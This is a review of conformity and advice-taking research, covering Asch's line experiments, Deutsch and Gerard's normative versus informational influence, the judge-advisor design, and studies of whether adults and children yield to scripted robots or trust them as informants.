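# Do people yield to machine judgment? Conformity and advice-taking experiments with robots, algorithms and AI

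## What conformity and advice-taking experiments measure

In social psychology, conformity means changing one's answer towards the answers that other people have already given. Researchers in the related field of advice-taking measure how far people move from a first estimate after seeing someone else's. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early twentieth century, at first with people as the group or adviser. More recently they have used machines in these roles, including robots that give wrong answers in unison, forecasting algorithms, and chatbots that give opinions on a moral dilemma. They want to know how readily people defer to a machine over their own judgment, and why.

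Why participants yield is harder to measure than whether they do. A participant who repeats a wrong answer may have decided that the others see better than he does, or he may think they are all mistaken and prefer not to disagree openly. The experimenter records the same answer in both cases. Researchers have put much of their ingenuity into telling the two apart, mostly by building on two designs, one with a group and one with a single adviser.

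### Asch's line task

In early studies of "suggestion", students gave their opinions, learned what a majority or some experts supposedly thought, and then gave their opinions again, usually closer to the majority's. Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, distrusted these studies. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he wondered whether some of the students had simply given the answers they thought a good subject should give. For his own experiments, he chose a question that anyone with normal eyesight could answer.

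The fullest account is in Asch (1956), *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. A male college student agrees to fill a place in an experiment on visual discrimination. The others are already waiting when he arrives, and he takes the only free seat, which is next to last in the speaking order. The others, usually seven to nine of them, are all confederates who pose as participants and give answers the experimenter has scripted. The experimenter stands two cards on the ledge of the blackboard. One shows a vertical line and the other shows three, numbered 1 to 3, exactly one of which is the same length as the line on the first card. Each person in turn calls out a number, and the experimenter writes it down without comment.

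There are 18 rounds. Everybody picks the right line on the first two. On the third, the single line is 3 inches long, and one confederate after another matches it with a line of 3¾ inches. The student answers after hearing all but one of them choose that line. On 12 of the 18 rounds, called the critical trials, the confederates unanimously give a wrong answer, off by ¾ inch to 1¾ inches. They answer correctly on the other six to stay credible. Asch told the confederates not to look straight at the student or act surprised at anything he said. Nobody argues with the student, and the session takes about 20 minutes.

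To check that the task was as easy as it looked, Asch had 37 students judge the same lines on their own, in writing. They got 0.7 per cent of the critical comparisons wrong. Among the 123 students who faced a majority, 36.8 per cent of the answers on critical trials were wrong in the majority's direction. (That count includes compromises, where a student picked a wrong line that was less wrong than the majority's.)

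Students varied widely around the average. Twenty-nine of the 123, or 24 per cent, never yielded. Six yielded on all twelve critical trials, and a little over a quarter yielded on eight or more. Students also tended to continue as they had begun. When Asch tripled the number of critical trials for another group, the rate of yielding barely changed from the first third to the last.

In these data, about three quarters of the students gave in to the group at least once, and 95 per cent defied it at least once. The British Psychological Society described a survey by Griggs of 20 recent textbooks, in which sixteen books gave the first figure and none gave the second.

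They also disagree about the overall error rate on critical trials, mostly because they merge different samples. The rate for all 123 students was 37 per cent, rounded. The 33 per cent fits only the largest of the three groups in that sample, 70 students from a small private college, whose rate was 33.4 per cent. The groups from two other colleges had rates of 43.0 and 39.3 per cent, and Asch found no statistically significant difference between the three. The 32 per cent comes from an earlier report, Asch (1951), *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments*, in which 68 per cent of answers were correct and 26 per cent of participants never gave way. *Conformity*, a textbook chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, attributes the 32 per cent to the 123 students of the later report. Adding to the confusion, Franzen and Mader's 2023 replication in Bern also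 found a rate of 33 per cent.

Asch then varied the size of the majority and reported the results in his 1955 article. Students facing a single opponent answered correctly on nearly every trial. Errors rose to 13.6 per cent of critical trials with two opponents and 31.8 per cent with three. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, made little difference.

Whether the majority was unanimous affected errors far more than whether it had more than three members. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, students erred only a quarter as often. A dissenter could reduce errors even by giving a wrong answer. In one variant the dissenter chose a line further from the truth than the majority's choice, and errors fell to 9 per cent. A dissenter whose choice was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's helped less, cutting the majority's effect by about a third. Asch also tested what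 happened when students lost their ally. If the ally joined the majority after six trials, the student's errors rose sharply, to roughly the level of people who had never had an ally. If he left the room for an appointment with the dean, they rose less.

Conformity also depends on whether people answer aloud. In a variation from the 1956 monograph, fourteen students arrived "late" and, on a pretext, wrote their answers down while the confederates continued to speak theirs. Errors dropped to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the usual rate, and nobody agreed with the majority's most extreme errors. The sample was small, and the privacy was imperfect because thirteen of the students assumed that the experimenter would later compare their sheets with the others' spoken answers. Full privacy might have reduced the rate further.

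These results all come from male American students in the 1950s. The standard check on how far they generalise is Bond and Smith's 1996 review of 133 studies that used Asch's task or variants of it. According to Adetula and colleagues, the review found that conformity had declined over the decades and was higher in collectivist cultures than in individualist ones, although 116 of the 133 studies took place in the United States and Europe. Because of the decline, Asch's 36.8 per cent is a poor baseline for experiments today that replace the confederates with robots. A fair comparison needs a group of human confederates in the same laboratory, in the same year, with participants from the same pool.

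### Two reasons for going along

Asch interviewed every student after the session. Some who had yielded said they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results, and some feared their odd answers would expose a defect in themselves. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, named the two motives mixed together in these accounts. Normative influence is yielding to meet other people's expectations, whether to win acceptance or avoid disapproval. Informational influence is yielding because one takes the others' answer "as evidence about reality".

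Their experiment tried to separate the two. They gave 101 students at New York University a version of Asch's task against a majority of three, once with the lines in view and once from memory, about three seconds after the lines had disappeared, for a total of 24 critical trials. Students who sat face to face with the confederates averaged 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Other students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. The experimenters told each of them that he was "Subject No. 3" and showed him lights that supposedly gave the other people's answers but were controlled by a hidden accomplice. These students averaged 5.92 errors.

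Removing the audience reduced yielding, as one would expect if part of it was normative. But students without an audience still erred on about a quarter of the trials, although people who judge such lines alone almost never do. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were treating the lights as information. They also acknowledged that many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so some of those 5.92 errors were probably normative too.

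In another condition, the experimenters kept the partitions and buttons but told students that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that the five most accurate groups would win tickets to a Broadway play. Errors more than doubled, to 12.47, so the students were wrong on half the trials even though they now had a reason to be accurate. Seven of the fifteen wrote afterwards that they felt an obligation to the others in their group, and nobody in the condition without a prize did. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence. That is plausible, but the prize also gave each student more reason to think that the other three were trying hard, which would be informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard anticipated this objection and argued that the others seemed equally motivated to be right in both conditions.

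The difficulty of the task can also help to distinguish normative from informational influence. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, state the usual rule of thumb, which assigns normative influence to tasks with clear answers and informational influence to ambiguous ones. If a person can plainly see the answer, other people's answers should add little to what he knows, but if the task is ambiguous, it makes sense to rely on them. Errors did rise with difficulty. Deutsch and Gerard's students averaged 2.60 errors when judging from memory and 2.20 with the lines in view. When Asch had eighteen students compare one line with another, they made errors on 56.7 per cent of critical trials when the true difference was a quarter of an inch, and on 25.7 per cent when it was three quarters.

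Task difficulty doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of influence, though. Deutsch and Gerard thought that informational influence was strong even in Asch's original task. They argued that a student with his eyes shut who heard several normal people agree about something in front of them would be right to bet heavily on it. They also expected people who are unsure of themselves to give in more easily to social pressure, so a hard task can raise both kinds of influence. And if everybody finds the task equally hard, no other individual's answer deserves more trust than one's own. A better test varies both the difficulty of the task and whether people answer in private. If people yield on an easy task but stop when they answer in private, the influence was mostly normative. If they still yield in private on a hard task, it was mostly informational.

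Privacy also helps distinguish public compliance (saying what the group says while privately keeping one's own view) from private acceptance (coming to believe it). Normative influence tends to produce compliance and informational influence tends to produce acceptance, but not always. Some students in Asch's experiments became convinced that the majority was right but still reported what they saw, because they thought that was their job. They had accepted the group's answer without complying with it, so a count of spoken errors would classify them as uninfluenced.

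Asch's confederates never gave reasons for their answers, so any influence they had was deference, which means adopting an answer because of who gives it. In persuasion, a person changes his mind because of the reasons offered, and would presumably do so whoever offered them. A chatbot usually gives its verdict together with several paragraphs of reasons, so a person who comes to agree with it may have deferred or been persuaded. An experimenter can separate the two by attaching different names to the same argument, or by giving the same source's verdict with and without its argument.

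### The judge-advisor design

The second basic design tests a participant, the "judge", without a group. The judge answers a question, often by estimating a number such as the weight of a person in a photograph. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's answer, and the judge gives a final answer, usually in private, which may be the same as the first.

Because the answers are numbers, the experimenter can measure how far the judge moved as well as whether he moved. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

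weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the judge first says 100, the adviser says 160, and the judge settles on 124. The judge moved 24 of the 60 units between his first answer and the advice, so the weight is 24/60, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it outright. The final answer is also a weighted average of the first answer and the advice: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 160 = 124.

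The measure can't be calculated when the advice equals the judge's first answer, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are very close, small movements produce extreme values. For example, a judge who says 100, hears 102 and settles on 105 has a weight of 2.5. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers commonly drop such cases or cut them off at 0 and 1, and the choice can shift an average. Like Asch's 36.8 per cent, the average also doesn't show how responses varied between people. A mean weight of 0.4 could result from everyone moving two fifths of the way towards the advice, or from four in ten people adopting it fully and the rest ignoring it. The formula doesn't work for questions with only two or three possible answers, so experimenters count how often people switch instead.

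The weight of advice does not show whether people trust a machine too much or too little, because that also depends on how good the machine is. Suppose a judge's and an adviser's errors are independent and centred on the truth, with variances J and A. If the judge gives the advice a weight w, the variance of the final answer's error is (1 − w)²J + w²A, which is smallest when w = J/(J + A). If the adviser is exactly as good as the judge, the best weight is 0.5. The judge in the example, who used 0.4, does almost as well, with an error variance 0.52 times what it would be without advice, compared with 0.50 at best. If the adviser's error variance is only a quarter of the judge's, the best weight is 0.8, and a weight of 0.4 leaves twice as much error variance as necessary (0.40 against 0.20).

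Results from the two designs need careful comparison because people in the judge-advisor design commit themselves to an answer before they learn what anyone else thinks, while people in Asch's task do not. Deutsch and Gerard tested what difference this makes. When students behind the partitions first wrote their own judgment on a sheet of paper, their errors fell from an average of 5.92 to 1.37, even though the experimenters had told them not to sign the sheet and that nobody would collect it. Students who wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial averaged 3.90. Recording a first answer reduces yielding, and every judge-advisor experiment has people do this. People who give little weight to a machine's advice in these experiments might well have given it more if they had heard from the machine first.

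### Computers as social actors

Deutsch and Gerard briefly considered whether a machine could exert normative influence. They imagined someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a measuring instrument, which has never been wrong in his experience, gave a different answer. He might well change his mind, they wrote, but this "could hardly be called a normative influence except in the most indirect sense". On this view, people can treat a machine's answer as evidence without wanting the machine's approval.

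Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon proposed instead that people apply social rules to computers automatically, whatever their expertise. This is known as the computers-as-social-actors hypothesis. The evidence came from studies that took findings about how people treat each other and tested them with a computer in place of one person. Vollmer and colleagues summarise several of these studies. People rated a computer more favourably when it asked for the evaluation itself than when they filled it in on another machine, much as people are kinder about a colleague's talk to his face. They applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices. They also preferred an electronic partner whose "personality" resembled their own.

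Being polite to a computer is a much smaller concession than denying what one can see. But if social responses to machines are automatic, as the hypothesis holds, then a row of robots that unanimously picks the wrong line in Asch's experiment should produce normative conformity in adults as well as children, even though the task is easy. If Deutsch and Gerard were right about instruments, people should ignore the robots when the answer is obvious and rely on them only when it is unclear and the robots seem likely to be right.

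The second half of that condition matters more with robots than it did with students. Asch's confederates were the participant's peers and could see as well as he could. Asch remarked that the situation would change if the majority wore thick glasses or a patch over one eye. A participant doesn't know how well a small plastic robot sees. If he ignores its answer, he may feel no social pressure from machines, or he may doubt that its camera is good enough.

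## Adults in a room with robots that give wrong answers

Between 2014 and 2022, several laboratories replaced Asch's confederates with small robots that recited scripted answers. These studies all came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so few participants had much experience of machines that could hold a conversation. Adults generally ignored the robots when they could plainly see the right answer, but sometimes followed them when it was unclear, though not in every experiment.

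### Three robots and an easy task

Vollmer and colleagues made the closest comparison between robots and people. They recruited 60 adults, aged 18 to 69, through the University of Plymouth and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. One group judged line lengths alone, one sat with three human confederates, and one sat with three 58-centimetre humanoid Nao robots. Everyone saw lines of the lengths Asch had used. As in his experiment, the confederates and robots answered wrongly on 12 critical trials and correctly on six neutral ones.

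The lines appeared on a 32-inch television, which was too narrow for the 40 inches Asch had left between the single line and its match. The lines were therefore closer together and slightly easier to compare. The participant sat at a table with the other three and always answered last.

A laptop controlled all the robots' answers, but the team tried to make the robots pass as fellow participants. They named them Snap, Crackle and Pop and gave each its own voice and eye colour. When new lines appeared, the robots turned their heads to the screen at different speeds, paused for about a second and spoke. Sometimes a robot looked at the participant for a second and a half after answering, to add some pressure. The experimenter made eye contact with the robots while explaining the task, and the information sheet described the study as research on visual discrimination in humans and robots.

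Human confederates made people much less accurate on critical trials. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth of those for people who worked alone (a difference of 1.64 in log-odds). For example, someone who would get 95 per cent of these trials right alone would get about 79 per cent right with the confederates. Of the wrong answers, 83 per cent matched the confederates' answers, compared with the 50 per cent expected if people had picked at random between the two wrong lines.

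The robots had no detectable effect. Participants in the robot group were slightly more accurate than those who worked alone (their log-odds were 0.26 higher), but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time if the robots had no effect (P = .48). The three groups did not differ significantly on the neutral trials, so company alone did not seem to impair their performance.

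However, each group had only twenty people. Vollmer and colleagues calculated that they had a 78 per cent chance of detecting a medium to large effect, and a lower chance of detecting a small one. The robot estimate has a standard error of 0.37, so its 95 per cent interval is about −0.47 to 0.99. At the bottom of that range, the robots would have cut the odds of a correct answer by more than a third. The interval for the human confederates, about −2.23 to −1.05, doesn't overlap with the robot interval. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adults yield less to these robots than to people, but weaker evidence that they don't yield to robots at all.

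It is also evidence about one kind of robot. Vollmer and colleagues point out that adults might form social bonds only with adult-sized robots, and that they did not ask participants how well they thought the robots could see. They nevertheless read the result as a challenge to the computers-as-social-actors hypothesis. Adults can evidently hold back a social response to robots, they argued, in a way that they cannot with people. (Children, whom they tested next, did follow the robots.)

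### Harder lines

*A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) found that people conformed to human peers but not to a group of four Nao robots, on both ambiguous and unambiguous items. This counts against the explanation that people ignore robots' answers only because the task is too easy. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

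The participants were 78 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Twenty-three sat with human confederates, 19 sat with robots, and two groups of 18 worked alone as baselines. Each robot wore its own outfit and spoke with the recorded voice of one of the human confederates. The hard line comparisons were the 15, out of 107, on which people working alone had made the most mistakes. The researchers added 15 that almost nobody got wrong. After a short warm-up with correct answers, the confederates and robots gave wrong answers on every comparison.

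On the easy lines, students made errors 2 per cent of the time alone and 1 per cent with the robots. The robots made no significant difference on the hard lines either, although human confederates did.

The same students also had to give the past tense of English verbs. The confederates and robots always used the regular ending, even when it was plainly wrong, as in "runned". Because each person at the table had a different verb, the student could conform only by applying the pattern to a new verb. For verbs with only an irregular past tense, students used the regular ending 6 per cent of the time when alone, 11 per cent with robots and 27 per cent with people. For verbs with both regular and irregular forms, such as "dive", the figures were 39, 43 and 59 per cent.

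Both robot figures for verbs are slightly above the baseline, but neither difference is significant. Across lines and verbs together, the robots' estimated effect on log-odds was 0.59 with a standard error of 0.84, which is compatible with anything from no effect to a fairly large one. The estimate for people was 3.88, with a slightly smaller standard error. As at Plymouth, the difference between people's and robots' influence is much clearer than the size of the robots' influence.

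Beckner and colleagues also found that, among students who sat with people, those who yielded more on the lines yielded more on the verbs. There was almost no such relationship in the robot group. Some people seem generally inclined to go along with others, and the robots did not bring out that inclination.

Shiomi and Hagita (2016), in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?*, suspected that four robots were too few. They used six Sotas, table-top humanoids 28 centimetres tall, and made the comparisons very hard, with wrong lines that differed from the right one by only 1 to 3 millimetres, seen from 1.8 metres away. (In Asch's main experiment the majority's errors were at least 19 millimetres.) Each of the 20 participants did the task three times: alone, after five of the robots had answered in turn, and after all six had answered in unison while the participant waited. Answering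 in unison was meant to make the robots' agreement more striking.

Participants reported more pressure when the robots spoke in unison, although the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale. They also made somewhat more errors than they did alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). They were no more likely to give the robots' wrong answer when the robots spoke together than when they took turns. Several participants described the synchronised robots as cute. The analysis covered only the 18 people who had made errors, and excluding the others raises the average error rate.

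Shiomi and Hagita later reported that six robots did produce conformity (*Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, 2019). Fifty-four new participants judged the same sort of lines with two, four or six robots. People agreed with the robots' wrong answers significantly more often in the six-robot group than in the two- or four-robot groups, which did not differ from each other. Women agreed more than men and were less confident in their own answers.

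The lines in this experiment were so hard to judge that people would often pick the robots' wrong line by mistake, and nobody can tell how often because no group worked alone. The only evidence for conformity is that participants agreed more with six robots than with four. In the 2016 experiment, people who heard the same number of robots answer in turn were not significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. Participants in the later study also rated the robots' influence on them about the same regardless of the number of robots. Each group had only 18 people, so the result needs a replication that includes a group working alone.

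### A game of interpretation

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, changed the task more radically. Thirty people each played a version of the card game Dixit with three MyKeepons, 15-centimetre-tall foam toys shaped like snowmen. In each round the players saw a word, such as "irony", and six whimsical drawings. Each player made a preliminary choice of the drawing that best fitted the word, and then a final choice. A fourth robot, on a screen, then announced the correct card.

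In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same card, a reasonable answer that differed from the participant's. The experimenters made the participant's first choice correct in three of these rounds and the robots' choice correct in the other three. Before making their final choice, half of the participants saw how many players had chosen each card, while the other half saw only the cards.

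Participants who saw the robots' choices switched to them in 29 per cent of the critical rounds, while participants who did not see them changed their answers in 6 per cent (p = .002). Two thirds of those who saw the choices switched at least once, compared with a fifth of those who did not. The robots did not speak during these rounds, so participants switched without hearing any argument from them.

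Salomons and colleagues compare their 29 per cent with the 37 per cent in Asch's experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Asch's students denied what they could see, while these players gave up one plausible interpretation for another. The players had also recorded a first answer, which tends to reduce yielding. No one played with human partners, so the experiment can't show whether people would have influenced the players more than the robots did.

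The study gives a better idea of why people yielded. When the researchers asked participants whether they had changed any answers because of the robots, and why, 69 per cent of those who had seen the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers. One said he or she "wasn't sure and they all seemed sure". Nobody mentioned peer pressure. In the one critical round where every participant had initially picked the same card, nobody switched.

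Participants also reacted to the robots' record. After switching to the robots' card, they switched again in the next critical round 55 per cent of the time if they found that the card was correct, compared with 29 per cent if they found that it was wrong. More than half of those who found it wrong never followed the robots again. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only about 26 switches by ten people, but they are what one would expect if participants were using the robots as a source of information and checking how good it was.

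The same questionnaire also gave some evidence of social pressure. According to Salomons and colleagues, participants who had seen the robots' choices reported more pressure to change their answers, and those who reported more pressure had switched more often. (The paper describes the scale as running from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree", which would reverse the finding, so the description is presumably the wrong way round.) In a larger follow-up, *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues had 63 people play a subjective game with three robots and concluded that the robots caused both normative and informational conformity.

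Other researchers have also found that people yield to machines. *Under Pressure* (Hertz and Wiese, 2018) compared groups of computers and robots to see whether conformity depended on the type of task and how human-like the group was. *Mixing It Up* (Hertz, Shaw and colleagues, 2019), which studied groups that combined people and computers, summed up the earlier work as showing that nonhuman groups can induce conformity under certain circumstances.

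Elson, Derrick and Merino (2022), in *Investigating Conformity and the Role of Personality in a Visual Decision Task*, recreated Asch's experiment with robot peers and reported conformity, which was related to participants' scores for the personality trait Openness. This would contradict the Plymouth and Canterbury results, but the study had only one condition. Without a comparison group who judged the same lines alone, it is hard to tell yielding from ordinary mistakes.

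### One robot among people

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) objected in *Adults still can't resist* that adults are seldom outnumbered by robots and are more likely to encounter a single robot in a group of people. They therefore used Asch's task with a robot as one member of the group, and found that the robot elicited normative conformity.

This is compatible with Vollmer and colleagues' result. A participant who contradicts a mixed group may care about the people's disapproval even if he doesn't care about the robot's. The robot could add to the pressure simply by giving the same answer as the people, which keeps the group unanimous.

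Qin and colleagues also made the robot disagree with the group. When it gave the correct answer, participants conformed less and were more accurate, although a human dissenter helped more. When it gave a different wrong answer, participants agreed with the majority less often but were no more accurate. But in Asch's experiments, participants made far fewer errors when a human dissenter gave an answer that was even more wrong than the majority's.

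A robot can therefore weaken a human majority's influence, even though robots by themselves have little effect on people's answers when the lines are easy to judge. This may be because a participant who already sees the right answer needs very little support to say it aloud. If a robot gives that answer first, the participant is no longer the only one in the room to disagree with the majority.

### Social cost and doubts about competence

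One explanation for adults' resistance is that a student who contradicts three other people may worry about what they think of him, but is unlikely to worry about what robots think. Beckner and colleagues similarly suggest that people felt no pressure from the robots because they did not think the robots had minds. This would explain why human confederates changed people's answers on the same lines where robots had no effect.

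Participants' reports of pressure are only weak evidence that robots exert normative influence. In the card game, feeling "pressure to change my answers" could mean fear of disapproval or a growing suspicion that one had chosen the wrong card. In Shiomi and Hagita's 2016 experiment, people who felt more pressure from the robots were not measurably less accurate. The follow-up to the card game is stronger evidence that robots can exert this influence by themselves, but it used a subjective game, not a task where people can see that the robots are wrong.

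The other explanation is that adults follow robots only when they both doubt their own answer and think the robots are competent. Some arithmetic shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a person thinks line A is the match and three robots all say B. If he is right 99.3 per cent of the time on his own, as Asch's control students were, and his errors fall equally on the two wrong lines, his own judgment favours A over B by about 284 to 1. If he thinks each robot is right half the time and that they make mistakes independently, each robot's answer favours B by 2 to 1, and the three together by 8 to 1. A is still about 35 times as likely as B, so he should stay with A.

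If the lines are so similar that a participant is right only half the time, what he sees makes A only twice as likely as B, and he should switch to B, the robots' answer. But if he thinks the robots are guessing, their answers give him no information, and he should ignore them however hard the lines are to tell apart.

If a participant thinks each of three human confederates is right 90 per cent of the time, their agreement favours B by 5,832 to 1, which outweighs even a clear view of the lines. Three robots that are each right 90 per cent of the time would be just as persuasive if they made mistakes independently. But if they run the same program, they may all make the same mistake, and then their three answers count as one and favour B by only 18 to 1. Participants may not reason this way. In Shiomi and Hagita's later experiment, they agreed more with six identical Sotas than with four,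 which is hard to explain if they treated the robots as copies of one another.

The competence explanation fits the card game well. Players changed their answer when they were unsure, kept it when the choice seemed obvious, and followed the robots less after a mistake. The explanation also fits an experiment by Midden and colleagues in which, according to Shiomi and Hagita, people conformed to on-screen computer agents only when the task was difficult.

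The Canterbury results on the hard lines are harder to explain, because students there had reason to doubt themselves and followed other people, but didn't follow robots. Salomons and colleagues attributed earlier failures to find conformity to tasks with an obvious correct answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because both Brandstetter's team and Shiomi and Hagita had used ambiguous lines. It's plausible that the students thought the robots had poor eyesight, but nobody measured this, and if we assume low trust whenever people don't conform, no result could count against that explanation.

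A more specific reason may be that the two tasks are uncertain in different ways. Comparing two lines depends on eyesight, and a participant has no particular reason to think a Nao's camera is better than his own eyes. In the card game, he has to guess which drawing somebody else considers the best match for a word such as "irony", and another player's guess is some evidence of that, even if the player is a robot. He also learned from the announcements of the correct card that the robots were sometimes right when he was wrong.

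Experiments with easy lines can't show which explanation is right. A better experiment would tell some participants that the robots had measured the lines accurately and others that the robots' cameras were poor, and have half of each group answer in private. If adults follow the robots described as accurate equally in private and in public, they are treating the robots as measuring instruments. If they follow them more in public, the robots exert some social pressure.

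The choice of robot would matter as well, because a toy seems an unlikely expert on length. Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023), in *Asch Meets HRI*, outlined a plan to run Asch's experiment with industrial robots, which people already work beside but researchers have seldom used in studies of robots' credibility. A factory worker might well trust such a robot's measurements over his own eyes without caring about its approval.

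## Children and robots

Vollmer and colleagues also ran their line experiment with children, who followed the robots that adults had ignored. In other experiments, children chose whether to believe a robot or a person about a fact, usually the name of an unfamiliar object. By about age five, children in these experiments generally believe whichever has been right before.

### An "eye test" with three robots

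Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 in an empty classroom at a primary school in the Plymouth area, over one school day. They told the children the task was an "eye test". Twenty-one children judged the lines alone, and the other 22 sat with the three Nao robots, which followed the same script as with the adults.

Children in the robot group made mistakes on 25 per cent of the critical trials, compared with about 13.5 per cent for children who worked alone, a difference of a little over one mistake per child. Of the mistakes in the robot group, 74 per cent matched the robots' answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. On the neutral trials, children were slightly more accurate with the robots than without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = .16).

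(The error rates follow from the test statistics in the paper, which gives the effect on critical trials as −0.37 in log-odds. This must be half the difference between the groups, as happens when software codes two groups as −1 and 1, because the standard error of 0.12 is too small for a full difference based on 516 answers.)

Distraction alone would not explain why 74 per cent of the children's wrong answers matched the robots', since it would not draw children to the robots' line over the other wrong one. Vollmer and colleagues argue instead that distraction would have lowered accuracy on the neutral trials too. This is weaker evidence, because the robots gave the right answer on those trials, so a distracted child who copied them would still have been correct.

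The experiment can't show whether robots influence children as much as other children do, since no participants were tested with child confederates. Vollmer and colleagues left out this condition because all but one of the children at the table would have had to act convincingly.

It is also unclear whose influence the children felt. The adult experimenter again treated the robots as fellow participants, this time in a test at school. Vollmer and colleagues concede that the children may have been responding to authority that the experimenter gave the robots. They argue that this would still count as peer pressure, because robots generally belong to somebody and may pass on their owner's influence. But a child who follows robots because an adult seems to vouch for them is partly deferring to the adult. The child might stop if the experimenter said that the robots often made mistakes, though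 no group heard this.

Vollmer and colleagues interpret the result as normative influence because the right answer was clear. But it was less clear to the children than to adults, since the children got about one in seven wrong on their own. A child with that error rate should favour his own answer over the robots' by about 13 to 1. If he thinks that each robot is right 60 per cent of the time and that they make mistakes independently, their agreement is evidence of 27 to 1 for their answer, and he should switch. So a child with only modest confidence in the robots could have followed them because he thought they were probably right. All the children answered aloud, and without a group that answered in private, we can't tell how much of the effect was social.

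The robots were all run from one laptop, so they weren't really independent, but children may not have taken this into account. Children consider how reliable an informant is from the age of three, but it is less clear that young children notice when several informants' answers depend on one another, according to *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*.

### Choosing between a robot and a person

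Developmental psychologists usually study children's trust in other people with a different design, called selective trust. In the classic version, described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The two then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the child decides whom to believe. Preschoolers tend to choose the person who was right before.

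A child in this design, unlike one judging lines, has no answer of her own to give up and no group to contradict, so her choice mostly reflects which informant she thinks knows more. The design tests informational influence fairly directly, but it can't show whether a child would give an answer she can see is wrong.

Young children learn from robots. Harris, DeSteno and colleagues (2017), in *Young Children Treat Robots as Informants*, found that children aged 3 to 5 remembered what two robots told them about unfamiliar animals. Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, had 102 three-year-olds learn new words from a pair of robots or a pair of inanimate machines. The children trusted an accurate robot more than an inaccurate one, especially if they believed the devices had psychological agency, such as the ability to think. The British Psychological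 Society's summary of the work said that accuracy alone was not enough to gain children's trust at this age.

In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann and colleagues (2023) had Canadian preschoolers choose between a Nao robot that had named objects correctly and a human who had named them wrongly. Five-year-olds learned significantly more new words from the robot, while three-year-olds accepted the robot's and the human's words equally often. The team got similar results with Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot, according to The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?*. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) used informants that did not speak. Three-year-olds again hesitated to follow an accurate robot over an inaccurate human, while five-year-olds followed the accurate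 robot even when it showed little sign of agency.

In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) showed each of 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 one informant, a robot or a human, that was either accurate or inaccurate. The younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, but the older ones treated the two alike. The study split the age groups at the median, 4.58 years, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*. Together with the Canadian results, this suggests that children stop trusting an unreliable human more than an unreliable robot between the ages of four and five.

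Young children sometimes favour robots over people. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a human naming objects. Children favoured whichever had been accurate, but when both had been accurate, they leaned towards the robot. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* reported that preference shifted towards the human with age. The Canadian and Singaporean studies differed in that the human had made mistakes, and young children were lenient towards that human. Children in the video study also liked the robot better in general, and the younger ones may have been choosing the more appealing character when accuracy didn't distinguish the two.

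### When a partner starts making mistakes

Children's trust also changes as they gain experience with an informant. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played an online word game with a partner shown in recorded videos, either a Nao robot or a young woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for an object. The participant then chose a name and learned whether it was correct. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

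At the start, when nobody knew how good the partner was, 62 per cent of children followed the robot's suggestion and 61 per cent followed the woman's, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The figures for adults were 80 and 82 per cent. After the partner's first mistake, most children and adults still followed it in the next round. After two mistakes, between 25 and 43 per cent of children still followed it in most conditions, compared with 39 to 64 per cent of adults. Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no significant overall difference to children or adults at any stage.

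The 6- and 7-year-olds lost trust fastest. After the first mistake, they followed the partner in 45 percentage points fewer rounds, compared with 33 points fewer for adults. The 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ significantly from either group. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have just started school take a word game more seriously as a test of learning, while adults know from experience that a source can make a few mistakes and still be useful. The adults also played unsupervised on an online research platform, so some may not have cared much about getting the names right.

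Adults readily followed a robot when they were guessing made-up words and had only their partner to rely on. They also kept following it for longer than schoolchildren did after it began to make mistakes. These results seem to conflict with the title of Vollmer and colleagues' paper, *Children conform, adults resist*, but the adults in that study were judging lines and could see the answer.

Children of all ages were also quicker to abandon a partner who gloated about having given the wrong answer, but adults were not. Older children trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic human. Flanagan and colleagues think they may have taken the human's apology for good manners. The odds of following the apologetic robot were 3.3 times those of following the apologetic human, but the analysis was exploratory and, with 28 children of all ages in each condition, the 95 per cent interval runs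 from 1.1 to 10.2.

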